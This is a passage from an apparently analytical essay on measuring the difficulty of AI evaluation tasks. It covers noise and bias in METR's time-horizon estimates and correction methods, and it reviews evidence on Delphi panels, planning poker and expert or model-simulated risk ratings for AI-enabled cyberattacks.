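The estimates may also be worse than METR's figure suggests, because METR could only check them on tasks that somebody completed, and it relies on estimates mostly for tasks that nobody completed. If a researcher estimates 10 hours for a task that would take most people 60, the baseliners will probably all give up, leaving no measured time to compare with the estimate. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite use an expert's estimate for lack of valid measured times, for example because too few people succeeded. In the first suite, researchers had estimated the times for only 12% of tasks.

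The 1.05 also measures only noise. METR's calculations assume that the errors centre on the true length, so they can't show whether researchers usually guess too high or too low. This would be hard to find out for long tasks, because only five of the longest have baselines. Even if researchers had estimated all five beforehand, the average error would be uncertain by a factor of 2.5 either way (e^(1.96 × 1.05/√5), at the usual 95% level). With that margin, METR couldn't tell whether the estimates were right on average or twice as long as they should be.

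### How much averaging helps

An evaluator who can't afford baselines could ask more people for estimates and take the geometric mean. If the raters' errors are independent, the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of raters. With two estimates it falls from 1.05 to 1.05/√2 ≈ 0.74, slightly lower than for one baseline. This looks like a good way to save money, since METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining by the time it published its first time horizons.

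But raters' errors are probably not independent. Two researchers who read the same task description may both fail to foresee that the usual recovery tool crashes on large files, and both will then guess too low. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ (rho), the standard deviation of the average of n estimates is

1.05 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term under the root approaches zero, leaving only the first. If the correlation were 0.5, for example, the standard deviation would never fall below 1.05 × √0.5 ≈ 0.74.

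| Number of raters | Standard deviation if independent | 80% within a factor of | Standard deviation if correlated at 0.5 | 80% within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 3.8 | 1.05 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 2.6 |

Under this assumption, it takes ten raters to match the accuracy of one baseline, and no number of raters can do better than two independent ones would. Timing more people works better, provided they work separately. Three successful baselines reduce the standard deviation to 0.45.

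Defenders of METR's results point out that time horizons on other benchmarks show similar trends. A critic writing at Transformer, a publication about AI, replies that annotators also guessed many of the human times on those benchmarks, so there are "too many correlated sources of error" for the agreement to be strong evidence.

### Why the longest tasks probably look too long

Even if estimates are right on average, the highest ones will tend to be too high. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that take 4 hours and 10 that take 16. The researchers estimate 80% of each group correctly, 10% at four times the true length, and 10% at a quarter of it.

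Eight of the 16-hour tasks are then listed correctly, but four 4-hour tasks are also listed at 16 hours, so a third of the tasks listed at 16 hours actually take 4. Another task is listed at 64 hours, although nothing in the suite takes that long. The researchers overestimated exactly as many tasks as they underestimated, but mistakes still accumulate among the tasks listed as long because there are more short tasks to misplace.

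METR thinks its time estimates are probably too high for most of its longest tasks. A model that solves a 4-hour task estimated at 16 hours gets credit for a 16-hour task, so the time horizons of the strongest models are probably too long.

The effect reverses for the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed four times out of five. This figure is more sensitive to long tasks whose estimates are too short. If a 16-hour task is listed at 4 hours and a model fails it, the model seems unreliable on 4-hour tasks. Noise in the estimates therefore flattens the fitted curve, which tends to raise a strong model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon.

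Failures on easy tasks can flatten the fitted curve and so lengthen a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon when METR did this analysis, occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit those failures, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end.

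### Two ways to correct for the noise

METR first lowered every task length above 8 hours to 8 hours, reasoning that several tasks probably do take at least that long. This reduced the horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Some horizons were still above 8 hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the long horizons. But the cap doesn't correct a 2-hour task listed at 6 hours, and lowering task lengths would have lowered the horizons somewhat even if the original figures were right.

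The other method is *SIMEX*, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can take the noise out of the task lengths, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. METR created 200 new versions of its data at each of several noise levels and recalculated the horizons each time. It then fitted a curve:

horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

λ (lambda) is the amount of added noise, where 1 means as much again as the data already contain, and k is how strongly the horizon responds. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of what the horizon would be with no noise at all. For Claude Opus 4.6, the results imply a k of about 0.45. Doubling the noise therefore raises the horizon by 57% on average, and removing it lowers the horizon by 36%.

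| Change to METR's analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| SIMEX | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Both | 5 h 20 min |

The correction is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Undoing a 150% rise means dividing by 2.5, so the correction could be anything from no cut to a 60% cut. METR roughly summarizes that noise in task lengths may inflate the best models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%.

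The table also shows that the choice of tasks affects the horizon at least as much as errors in task lengths do. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up only about 15% of the suite, shortens the horizon slightly more than SIMEX does. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

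Evaluators can make their results less sensitive to bad estimates by using one slope for all models, instead of giving each model its own as METR normally does. With a shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little over 8 hours, and SIMEX lowers it by only 6%. The shared slope also best predicted results on groups of tasks that METR had left out of the fit.

### Effects on the speed of progress

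An error that grows with task length, unlike one that multiplies every length by the same factor, would change the doubling time, though perhaps not by much. In its January note, METR says its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, which is about 13.3 doublings. If the error grows steadily until the longest tasks look twice as long as they are, the true range is 12.3 doublings and the true doubling time is about 8% longer than the published one.

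This reassurance is weaker for the last year or two than for the long-run trend, because recent models' horizons depend on long tasks, most of which have no baselines. METR's SIMEX correction barely changed the horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5 but reduced those of later models. If the correction is right, some of the recent acceleration comes from errors in task lengths.

An independent reanalysis also found that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, treated human times as uncertain instead of exact and carried that uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.

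Those results assume that errors mostly cancel. ErnestScribbler also tested a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times, which moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR's figure for baselines implies a similar factor, since e^0.78 is about 2.2. A bias of this size would be hard to notice because it is no larger than the ordinary variation between baseliners.

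ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's harder tasks had stronger baseliners, and has asked METR for the data. If the harder tasks did, their measured times are shorter than they would have been with the same baseliners on every task, and progress has been faster than the published trend.

The estimates are likely to matter more in future. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The lengths of the new tasks are estimates. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a separate appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining.

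### Whether the measured times are right

These comparisons treat baselines as the standard, but some critics doubt the baselines too. One of them wrote a task for HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's suite. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, this critic objects that baseliners had an incentive to drop tasks when they weren't making progress, and that METR stopped most attempts at around eight hours. Kwa and colleagues had already conceded that counting only successful attempts biases the baselines, and both problems add to that bias.

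In the contributor's example, one task takes people between 1 and 10 hours and another takes between 1 and 100, with all times in each range equally likely. If METR stops everyone at 8 hours, the successful attempts at both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours. Both tasks then get the same measured length, although the first takes 5.5 hours on average and the second takes more than 50.

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. METR's SIMEX correction is about as large but lowers them, so making only one of the two corrections could make the estimate less accurate.

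The contributor trusts the estimates even less. Nobody completed the contributor's task under METR's conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they reported honestly but is uneasy that METR's payments rewarded exaggeration. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which can't both be right.

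Task authors may want their tasks to look hard, and using central evaluators doesn't remove this incentive problem unless they also check where their information comes from. An estimate by METR's researchers, for example, may rest on a figure from someone with a financial interest in it.

Barry, who wrote METR's March analysis, explains that METR's public data mark each task length as a baseline or an estimate. To test how much the estimates matter, Barry repeated METR's original analysis without the tasks with estimated lengths and was surprised to find almost no difference. With or without them, the overall trend pointed to models completing month-long tasks before 2030.

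The contributor suggests that METR may have corrected well for bias, or that the estimated tasks were so hard that no model solved them. In the second case, listing a task at 10 hours rather than 18 hardly matters, because a model with a one-hour horizon should fail it either way. The contributor warned that such errors would start to matter as models improved. If baselines are too short and estimates too long, models that move from baselined tasks to estimated ones will seem to improve faster than they do. The strongest models have since reached the long tasks, so the original test now provides little evidence about current horizons.

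METR researchers replied to the post. One said METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error margins, because good tasks are so expensive, and wished every task had a baseline. Another said METR is most confident that there is some exponential trend on its tasks, less confident about the doubling time, and least confident about the exact horizons. The researchers thus concede much of the criticism about individual task lengths. METR's reasons for leaving out failed attempts still apply, but they justify excluding only some failures.

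### A trial that compared maintainers with outside experts

METR's 2025 randomised trial of AI coding tools compared predictions from developers and outside experts with measured working times. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. Among the outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. The measured result was a 19% increase in working time with AI.

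| Who predicted | Predicted time with AI, relative to without | Measured | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, beforehand | 0.76 | 1.19 | 1.6 |
| Developers, afterwards | 0.80 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Machine learning experts | 0.62 | 1.19 | 1.9 |
| Economists | 0.61 | 1.19 | 2.0 |

The practitioners' estimates were closer than the outsiders', but everyone expected AI to speed up the work, and it slowed it down. Doing the work barely improved the developers' estimates, since they still thought afterwards that AI had saved them 20%. This suggests that practitioners' impressions of their own speed shouldn't replace timing them.

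This study is only indirect evidence about who should rate evaluation tasks. The raters predicted how much a tool would change working time, not how long a task takes. They may also have shared a belief that AI tools save time, which could mislead people who are good at estimating ordinary jobs. The outside experts were also not central evaluators with records of past tasks.

The measured slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, but didn't consider its estimate of the size reliable. Some developers had become unwilling to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR has since piloted a design in which everyone uses AI but people get different models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4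 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6.

A direct test of who best judges the difficulty of evaluation tasks would have practitioners and central evaluators estimate how long the same tasks take, then time qualified people doing them. METR's March analysis had only its own researchers' estimates, and the 2025 trial used ordinary project work rather than evaluation tasks. In Anthropic's test, developers and a model estimated the same software tickets, but no central team did. METR could run this comparison fairly cheaply by asking a specialist for a separate estimate whenever its researchers estimate a task that baseliners are about to attempt.

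## Whether structured discussion reduces the error

If four researchers rate the database task and none knows that the usual recovery tool crashes on large files, averaging their estimates won't help. Discussion might, if someone in the room has used the tool and mentions it. But discussion can also make estimates worse, because people tend to stay close to the first number they hear (*anchoring*) and to defer to whoever is senior or talks most. Delphi and planning poker are procedures for sharing what people know while limiting these influences. The studies that tested them used general-knowledge questions, economic forecasts and software projects, not AI evaluation tasks.

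### How a Delphi panel works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for questions on which experts have opinions but no firm knowledge. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes an early trial. Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to attack the United States, according to heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

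To rate an evaluation task this way, a coordinator would first ask each expert separately, in writing, how long the task takes. The coordinator would then send everyone the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, without names, and ask for a new estimate. Experts outside that range would revise their answer or defend it, and the coordinator would pass their reasons on in the next round. The median of the last round would be the panel's answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires.

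*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains the purpose of these rules. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people. Passing everything through a coordinator keeps out talk that concerns the group's own interests more than the question. Because the result is a median, the panel can finish without anyone having to give in, which reduces the pressure to conform.

Writing the first estimate alone also prevents anchoring on a colleague's number, but the group's median becomes an anchor once people see it. Dalkey had university students answer questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, showed them the median and the middle half of the answers, and asked again. How far students moved depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the truth. Still, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and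 it stayed the same on 80.

Dalkey's explanation is that the students who kept their first answer were generally more accurate than those who changed it. Suppose a task takes 8 hours. Two people who know the work estimate 7 and 9 hours, and two who are guessing say 2 and 3. The median is 5. If the guessers move to 5 and the others keep their estimates, the median rises to 6, even though nobody has shared any facts about the task. If the people who keep their estimates are wrong, the same process moves the median in the wrong direction.

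The second round also makes a panel look more certain than it should. Dalkey found that the students' answers converged more than their gain in accuracy justified. If a Delphi panel's estimates end up within an hour of each other, an evaluator should therefore trust that agreement less than if the experts had agreed before seeing the median.

### Delphi against averages and open discussion

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions.

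| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual estimates combined without any interaction | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Groups that discussed freely | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The first result would be surprising if Delphi made no difference, since 14 coin tosses produce 12 or more heads only about once in 150 tries. The second result is much weaker evidence, because six tosses produce five or more heads about once in nine tries. A count of studies also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

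Dalkey's own comparisons of questionnaires with open discussion gave mixed results. Ten graduate students answered 20 questions in two groups, which alternated between questionnaires and face-to-face discussion. Questionnaires gave the better answer 13 times and discussion 7 times, a difference that could easily be chance. In another experiment, 23 people answered alone, saw the medians and answered again, then talked in groups of two or three. Seeing the medians improved eight of the group's answers and worsened four. The conversations improved nine and worsened eight.

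Dalkey also reports an experiment by Campbell in which groups of graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Some groups used Delphi, and the others could use any method they liked. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices and the other groups on two. Campbell then had the groups discuss a few of the indices face to face. Discussion made most of the Delphi groups' forecasts worse but improved most of the other groups' forecasts.

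Such results are hard to interpret partly because laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original. Rowe and Wright complain that researchers often failed to control how much the panellists knew and what kind of feedback they received. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which introduces their review, adds that validation studies are few and often leave out relevant conditions.

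The missing information about expertise matters a great deal for task ratings. Dalkey found that passing on people's reasons as well as their numbers didn't improve accuracy. But students guessing at the number of telephones in Africa have few reasons worth passing on, so the experiment can't show how much a panel would gain from hearing the better-informed reasons of someone who has repaired a damaged database. Rowe and Wright also think that a Delphi panel run as its inventors intended might do better than the laboratory versions.

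### A round of planning poker

Delphi takes a lot of organising, and software companies seem to have used it rarely. *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004) cites a study of 145 projects at an outsourcing company, where three estimates came from Delphi and 104 from a project manager working alone. The software engineer Barry Boehm adapted Delphi into Wideband Delphi, in which the experts meet and talk between rounds. Planning poker is a variant of Wideband Delphi, according to Shape of Code's *Delphi and group estimation* (2021).

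*Agile Effort Estimation* (Poženel, Fürst and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. Each team member holds a set of cards with rising numbers, usually from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on). Someone presents a piece of work, and the team asks questions about it without mentioning estimates. Everyone then picks a card privately, and they all turn them over together. The people with the highest and lowest cards explain their thinking, the team discusses it, and everyone picks again. They repeat this until they agree.

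| Source of error | What Delphi does | What planning poker does |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the first number | Experts write their first estimates alone | Nobody mentions a number until all the cards turn over |
| Deference to senior or talkative people | Nobody learns who gave which estimate | The first card is private, but everyone then sees who played it |
| Pressure to agree | The result is a median, so disagreement can remain | Nothing, since the team continues until it agrees |
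| Forgotten subtasks | Experts with unusual estimates give reasons in writing | The highest and lowest estimators explain themselves aloud |

Planning poker protects estimators from each other's influence only until they first reveal their estimates. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) warns that optimism, anchoring and dominant voices can still affect the result. *Decisions and Delphi* observed seven groups discussing estimates for a small project and found that confidence and consensus were more closely related to personality than to expertise or years of experience.

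Suppose three central evaluators and a database specialist estimate how many hours the damaged database would take a skilled newcomer.

| Rater | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Evaluator 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Evaluator 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Specialist | 13 | 8 |

After the first reveal, the specialist explains that the usual tool will crash and the newcomer will have to work around it. One of the evaluators who played a 3 points out that the scoring program checks only a sample of the recovered records, so nobody needs to verify them all. The specialist had allowed several hours for that. Everyone now plays an 8.

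The plain average of the first cards is 6 hours, and their geometric mean is 4.9 hours. If baseliners need 9 hours, the estimate reached after discussion is too low by a factor of about 1.1, and the plain average by a factor of 1.5. *Planning poker*, a guide from the training company Mountain Goat Software, lists averaging too quickly among a team's bad habits. Averaging here would have ended the round before anyone heard about the crash.

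But suppose the specialist was remembering an old version of the tool, the current one works, and baseliners need only 4 hours. The discussion has then moved the estimate from 6 hours to 8, further from the truth. And if a fourth evaluator had replaced the specialist and also estimated 3 hours, the first-round average would have been 3.5 hours, no amount of discussion would have brought up the crash, and the team would probably have settled on 3.

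### Group estimates and the hours projects took

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen tested open discussion, without cards, on 20 professionals at a Norwegian web development company, five from each of four roles: managing clients, managing projects, designing for users, and programming. Everyone read the specification for a real project, an online version of a technical encyclopaedia, and spent 45 to 60 minutes alone estimating the work. They then formed five groups with one person from each role, and each group had about an hour to agree on an estimate. The project actually took 2,365 hours.

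| Group | Range of first estimates (hours) | Average of first estimates | Group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960–1,500 | 1,155 | 1,100 |
| B | 585–1,820 | 1,274 | 1,500 |
| C | 220–1,850 | 908 | 1,550 |
| D | 547–914 | 685 | 1,339 |
| E | 900–2,286 | 1,418 | 2,251 |
| All | 220–2,286 | 1,088 | 1,548 |

Discussion raised the estimate in four of the five groups, and the average estimate rose from 46% to 65% of the actual hours. Group D's estimate was higher than any of its members' own, so no average of their four numbers could have produced it. The groups sometimes identified necessary work that none of their members had listed, and five participants said their own estimates had been lower mainly because they had forgotten some activities. One programmer in group C was not persuaded and still thought after the discussion that 220 hours would be enough.

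Almost everyone had started far too low, so anything that raised the estimates would have made them more accurate. Doubling each group's first average would have come closer than discussion did in four of the five groups. Nobody could have known in advance that two was the right multiplier, but a company with records of past overruns might have chosen a similar one. No group estimated twice without talking, so part of the increase may have come from spending a second hour thinking about the specification. The experiment also covered only one project at one company.

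Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen wanted to correct textbooks that warn against group estimates. Those warnings are based on psychological research in which discussion made risky or optimistic decisions more extreme. They think their groups did better because the members had different jobs and noticed different parts of the work. They also suggest that open discussion may suit software estimation better than Delphi does, since people can share experience more easily face to face than through a coordinator.

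Planning poker's record in working companies is less impressive. *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker* (Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen, 2007) describes a software project in which a group used planning poker to estimate half of the tasks and individual developers estimated the other half. For the planning poker tasks, the agreed estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than the averages of the group members' individual estimates. But they were only about as accurate as the estimates that developers made alone for the other tasks.

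*Know when to hold ‘em, know when to fold ‘em*, a set of slides by Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold, reports that the team had only four to six people. The slides calculate error as the actual time minus the estimate, divided by the smaller of the two, so a task that takes twice as long as expected scores 1 and one that takes half as long scores −1. The median error was zero for both planning poker and individual estimates. The average was 0.33 for planning poker, because some of those tasks overran, and −0.04 for individual estimates.

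*Using Planning Poker for Combining Expert Estimates in Software Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, Haugen and Benestad, 2008) appears to analyse the same project in more detail, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence. A summary on the software blog Chuniversiteit describes the improvement over averaging as small. One possible reason is that first estimates acted as anchors. People were often willing to raise their estimates by an hour or to the next card, but the final figure was rarely far from the first average.

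The median time spent on planning poker tasks was also twice that spent on the others, though those tasks may just have been harder. But developers removed about twice as many control statements from the code on these tasks, a sign that they were simplifying it, and the researchers wonder whether discussion led people to do more thorough work. If so, the estimating procedure changed the work being estimated. This shouldn't affect evaluation tasks as long as the baseliners don't take part in the discussion.

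A second company, in the UK, compared planning poker with unstructured discussion over four software releases, two with each method. The median error was again zero for both, but planning poker tended to give estimates that were too high, with an average error of −0.26 relative to the actual time, compared with −0.08 for unstructured discussion. Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold ask whether the estimates were really too high or the developers tended to finish early. The same doubt applies to every median error of zero, since developers who know an estimate can adjust their work to match it. Planning poker estimates tended to be too low in the Norwegian company and too high in the UK one, so an evaluator has no standard correction to apply to them.

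Other group methods seem to work about as well and may take less time. Poženel and colleagues had 29 students in eight teams use planning poker and two alternatives in which people first place tasks on a scale individually and then discuss only the disputed ones. Once the students were used to the methods, accuracy didn't differ significantly, and the alternatives took half the time. Poženel and Hovelja's earlier study, *A Comparison of the Planning Poker and Team Estimation Game*, found that 12 student teams estimated more accurately when they ordered the tasks by effort before giving any of them a number. This fits the evidence from exam questions that people judge relative difficulty better than absolute difficulty.

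### Experts, students and strangers

*On using planning poker for estimating user stories* (Mahnič and Hovelja, 2012) reports that planning poker, a form of structured discussion, made students' estimates less accurate but tended to improve experts' estimates. The study analyses ten of the thirteen student teams that built the same web-based system for student records. The students' individual estimates for user stories, which are short descriptions of features, were too optimistic, and planning poker made them more so. A group of experts also used planning poker to estimate the same stories. Their agreed estimates were much closer to the actual effort than the students' were, and tended to be more accurate than the average of the experts' initial individual estimates.

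This is the most direct evidence that discussion helps only if the people talking know something useful. A student who has never connected an application to a university database can't warn the others how long it takes, and hearing three teammates call a feature easy probably makes it seem even easier. But there was only one group of experts, and they were apparently predicting someone else's work, while the students were predicting their own. Jørgensen's review found that expertise improves estimates mainly when the estimator isn't involved in the work, so the difference between the experts and the students may not be due to knowledge alone.

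Jørgensen thought it was only sometimes true that the people most competent at a task should estimate it. Advocates of planning poker make a stronger claim for practitioners, and Mountain Goat Software's *Does Planning Poker work?* cites him as concluding that the most competent people should estimate the task. In the online encyclopaedia experiment, the programmers' first estimates averaged 665 hours and the client managers' averaged 1,487, although the programmers knew far more about writing the code. Each role had only five people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Moløkken-Østvold suggests that technical staff add up individual steps and forget some of them, and that they may also give low estimates to appear skilled.

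Outsiders might still do well if a procedure made up for what they don't know. *Playing Planning Poker in Crowds* (Alhamed and Storer, 2021) tested this with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The workers used limited information to estimate how long it would take to resolve issues from open-source projects. They chose from options between one hour and two weeks and had to justify their choice. Alhamed and Storer's earlier trials had convinced them that the approach was feasible.

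Shape of Code reanalysed data from 30 of these issues. The researchers had selected the 30 from 419, partly because these issues had enough detail to estimate. Of 506 estimates, 321 passed a quality check that removed those with poor justifications or other problems. Only 153 of the 321 came from the first round. Workers in later rounds could see earlier estimates before making their own, so they lacked planning poker's main protection against anchoring.

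The selection of issues favours outsiders more than most real work would. If a description contains everything that affects how long an issue takes, an outsider can use it as well as a maintainer can. Many issues in the original pool may have depended on things only the maintainers knew, and discussion can't reveal, for example, that a tool crashes if nobody in the group has used it.

Sackman reported a similar result for Delphi in a critique that RAND itself published. Panels of experts and panels of laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers, though many studies had used a loose definition of "expert". A good procedure may let laypeople match experts, but it is at least as likely that expertise gave no advantage on the questions asked, such as what technology will look like in thirty years. Expertise can help in estimating task length, because some people have done similar work and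 know how long it took.

For an evaluation team, this makes the choice of people more important than the choice of procedure. Four central evaluators who follow every rule of planning poker will still miss the crash, which a specialist can tell them about in a minute. The evaluators also have useful knowledge, for example of how the task is scored and what a newcomer won't know. None of these studies tested a panel of central evaluators with one specialist, although such a panel would cost little more than the evaluators alone. The encyclopaedia experiment came closest because its groups mixed roles. The client managers' initial estimates were the most accurate in two of the five groups, although they would not have written any of the code. The programmers' initial estimates were not the most accurate in any group.

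## Risk ratings, where there is no measured answer

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen could compare their groups' estimates with the 2,365 hours that the online encyclopaedia took. Nobody can do this with most risk ratings, because the harm is rare and may never happen.

Suppose one expert thinks a certain AI capability creates a 0.3% chance of catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 1.5%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 97% if the first expert is right and 86% if the second is, so such a decade would be very weak evidence about who is right. It would take about 190 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the first expert by ten to one.

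Safeguards make the ratings even harder to score. If a developer believes the higher rating and restricts its model, the harm becomes less likely, and a decade without harm no longer tests the original rating. Many ratings also concern a situation that nobody will observe, such as a criminal group using a model that can solve one particular puzzle but nothing harder. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) add in *Scalable Delphi* that any single outcome is consistent with a wide range of underlying probabilities. Researchers can still check whether raters agree and how well they do on related questions that have answers.

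### Two groups, two answers

The malware workshop of March 2025 followed the IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the material and make a first estimate on their own. They then see each other's figures and reasons, discuss them with a moderator, and make a second estimate. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and let the experts share evidence. Unlike in planning poker, the experts don't have to agree, and the researchers combine the final estimates mathematically.

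Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and nine took part. Two left after the first hour, so seven rated all five tasks. The researchers excluded two of those seven for misinterpreting the question. The experts worked in two groups with the same material and had 15 minutes per task, including 5 for discussion. The last two columns show each group's average final estimate for four of the tasks.

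| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Chance of creating malware, Group A | Chance of creating malware, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too unlike real malware development, which involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well. Both arguments are plausible, and the puzzle results can't show which is right.

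For Pickle Jail, discussion narrowed the range of estimates within each group but widened the gap between the group averages from 18 points to 25. The estimates of Group A's three experts went from between 40% and 60% to between 55% and 60%, while those of Group B's two experts went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. If the researchers had run only Group A, they would have seen near agreement and had no sign that another group would settle on a much lower figure. The groups were tiny, so the difference may be due to who happened to be in each one.

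Discussion probably corrected some misunderstandings. One expert in Group B first gave the easiest task 75%, far above everyone else, then lowered this to 30% after the discussion. But experts also asked questions that the scenario didn't answer, such as how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Experts who assumed different answers could give different probabilities without disagreeing.

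The order of the tasks may also have raised the later ratings. The experts saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said they had felt inclined to give a higher rating each time. The researchers could have tested this by showing the tasks to the groups in different orders.

### Multiplying the estimates

Malware creation is only one step in an attack. For the study published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues estimated the total harm from nine kinds of attack as

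expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Human experts made estimates for one of these scenarios, in which criminals use ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) against small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made two rounds of estimates, with a moderated discussion in between. The scenario had ten factors to rate at five levels of model capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

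For each factor, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The researchers turned these answers into probability distributions. They then repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and combined the values. Disagreement between experts therefore widens the range of possible losses instead of being averaged out.

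Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and only the disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The researchers note that this may simply be because a probability can't exceed 1. The formula multiplies the quantities together, so disagreements about them compound. If one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each twice another's, their estimates of expected loss differ by a factor of eight, even if they agree on every probability.

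Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was about as confident when far from the group as when close to it. That confidence may be justified, because a lone dissenter may be the only person who knows something important, like the specialist who knew the recovery tool would crash. The researchers acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value.

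Some answers look like mistakes. One expert apparently ignored the starting value for criminals without AI and gave a figure only a third of it. Another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

### Models playing the experts

Nine attack scenarios require thousands of estimates, too many for a human panel. So Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and compared its estimates with the human panel's on the ransomware scenario.

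The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were as much as 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied, the human panel's expected increases in total risk were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which panel is closer to the truth, but a developer could reach opposite decisions about safeguards depending on which it used.

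The simulated experts also varied less than the people did. This could be agreement, but one model playing five roles is likely to repeat the same errors in each. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, although their instructions said the imagined AI could also do all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's judgments of difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking. They also suggest that people's estimates may have risen steadily because people saw all the tasks together, which would fit the upward pull participants felt in the malware workshop.

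Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one figure at a time, and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

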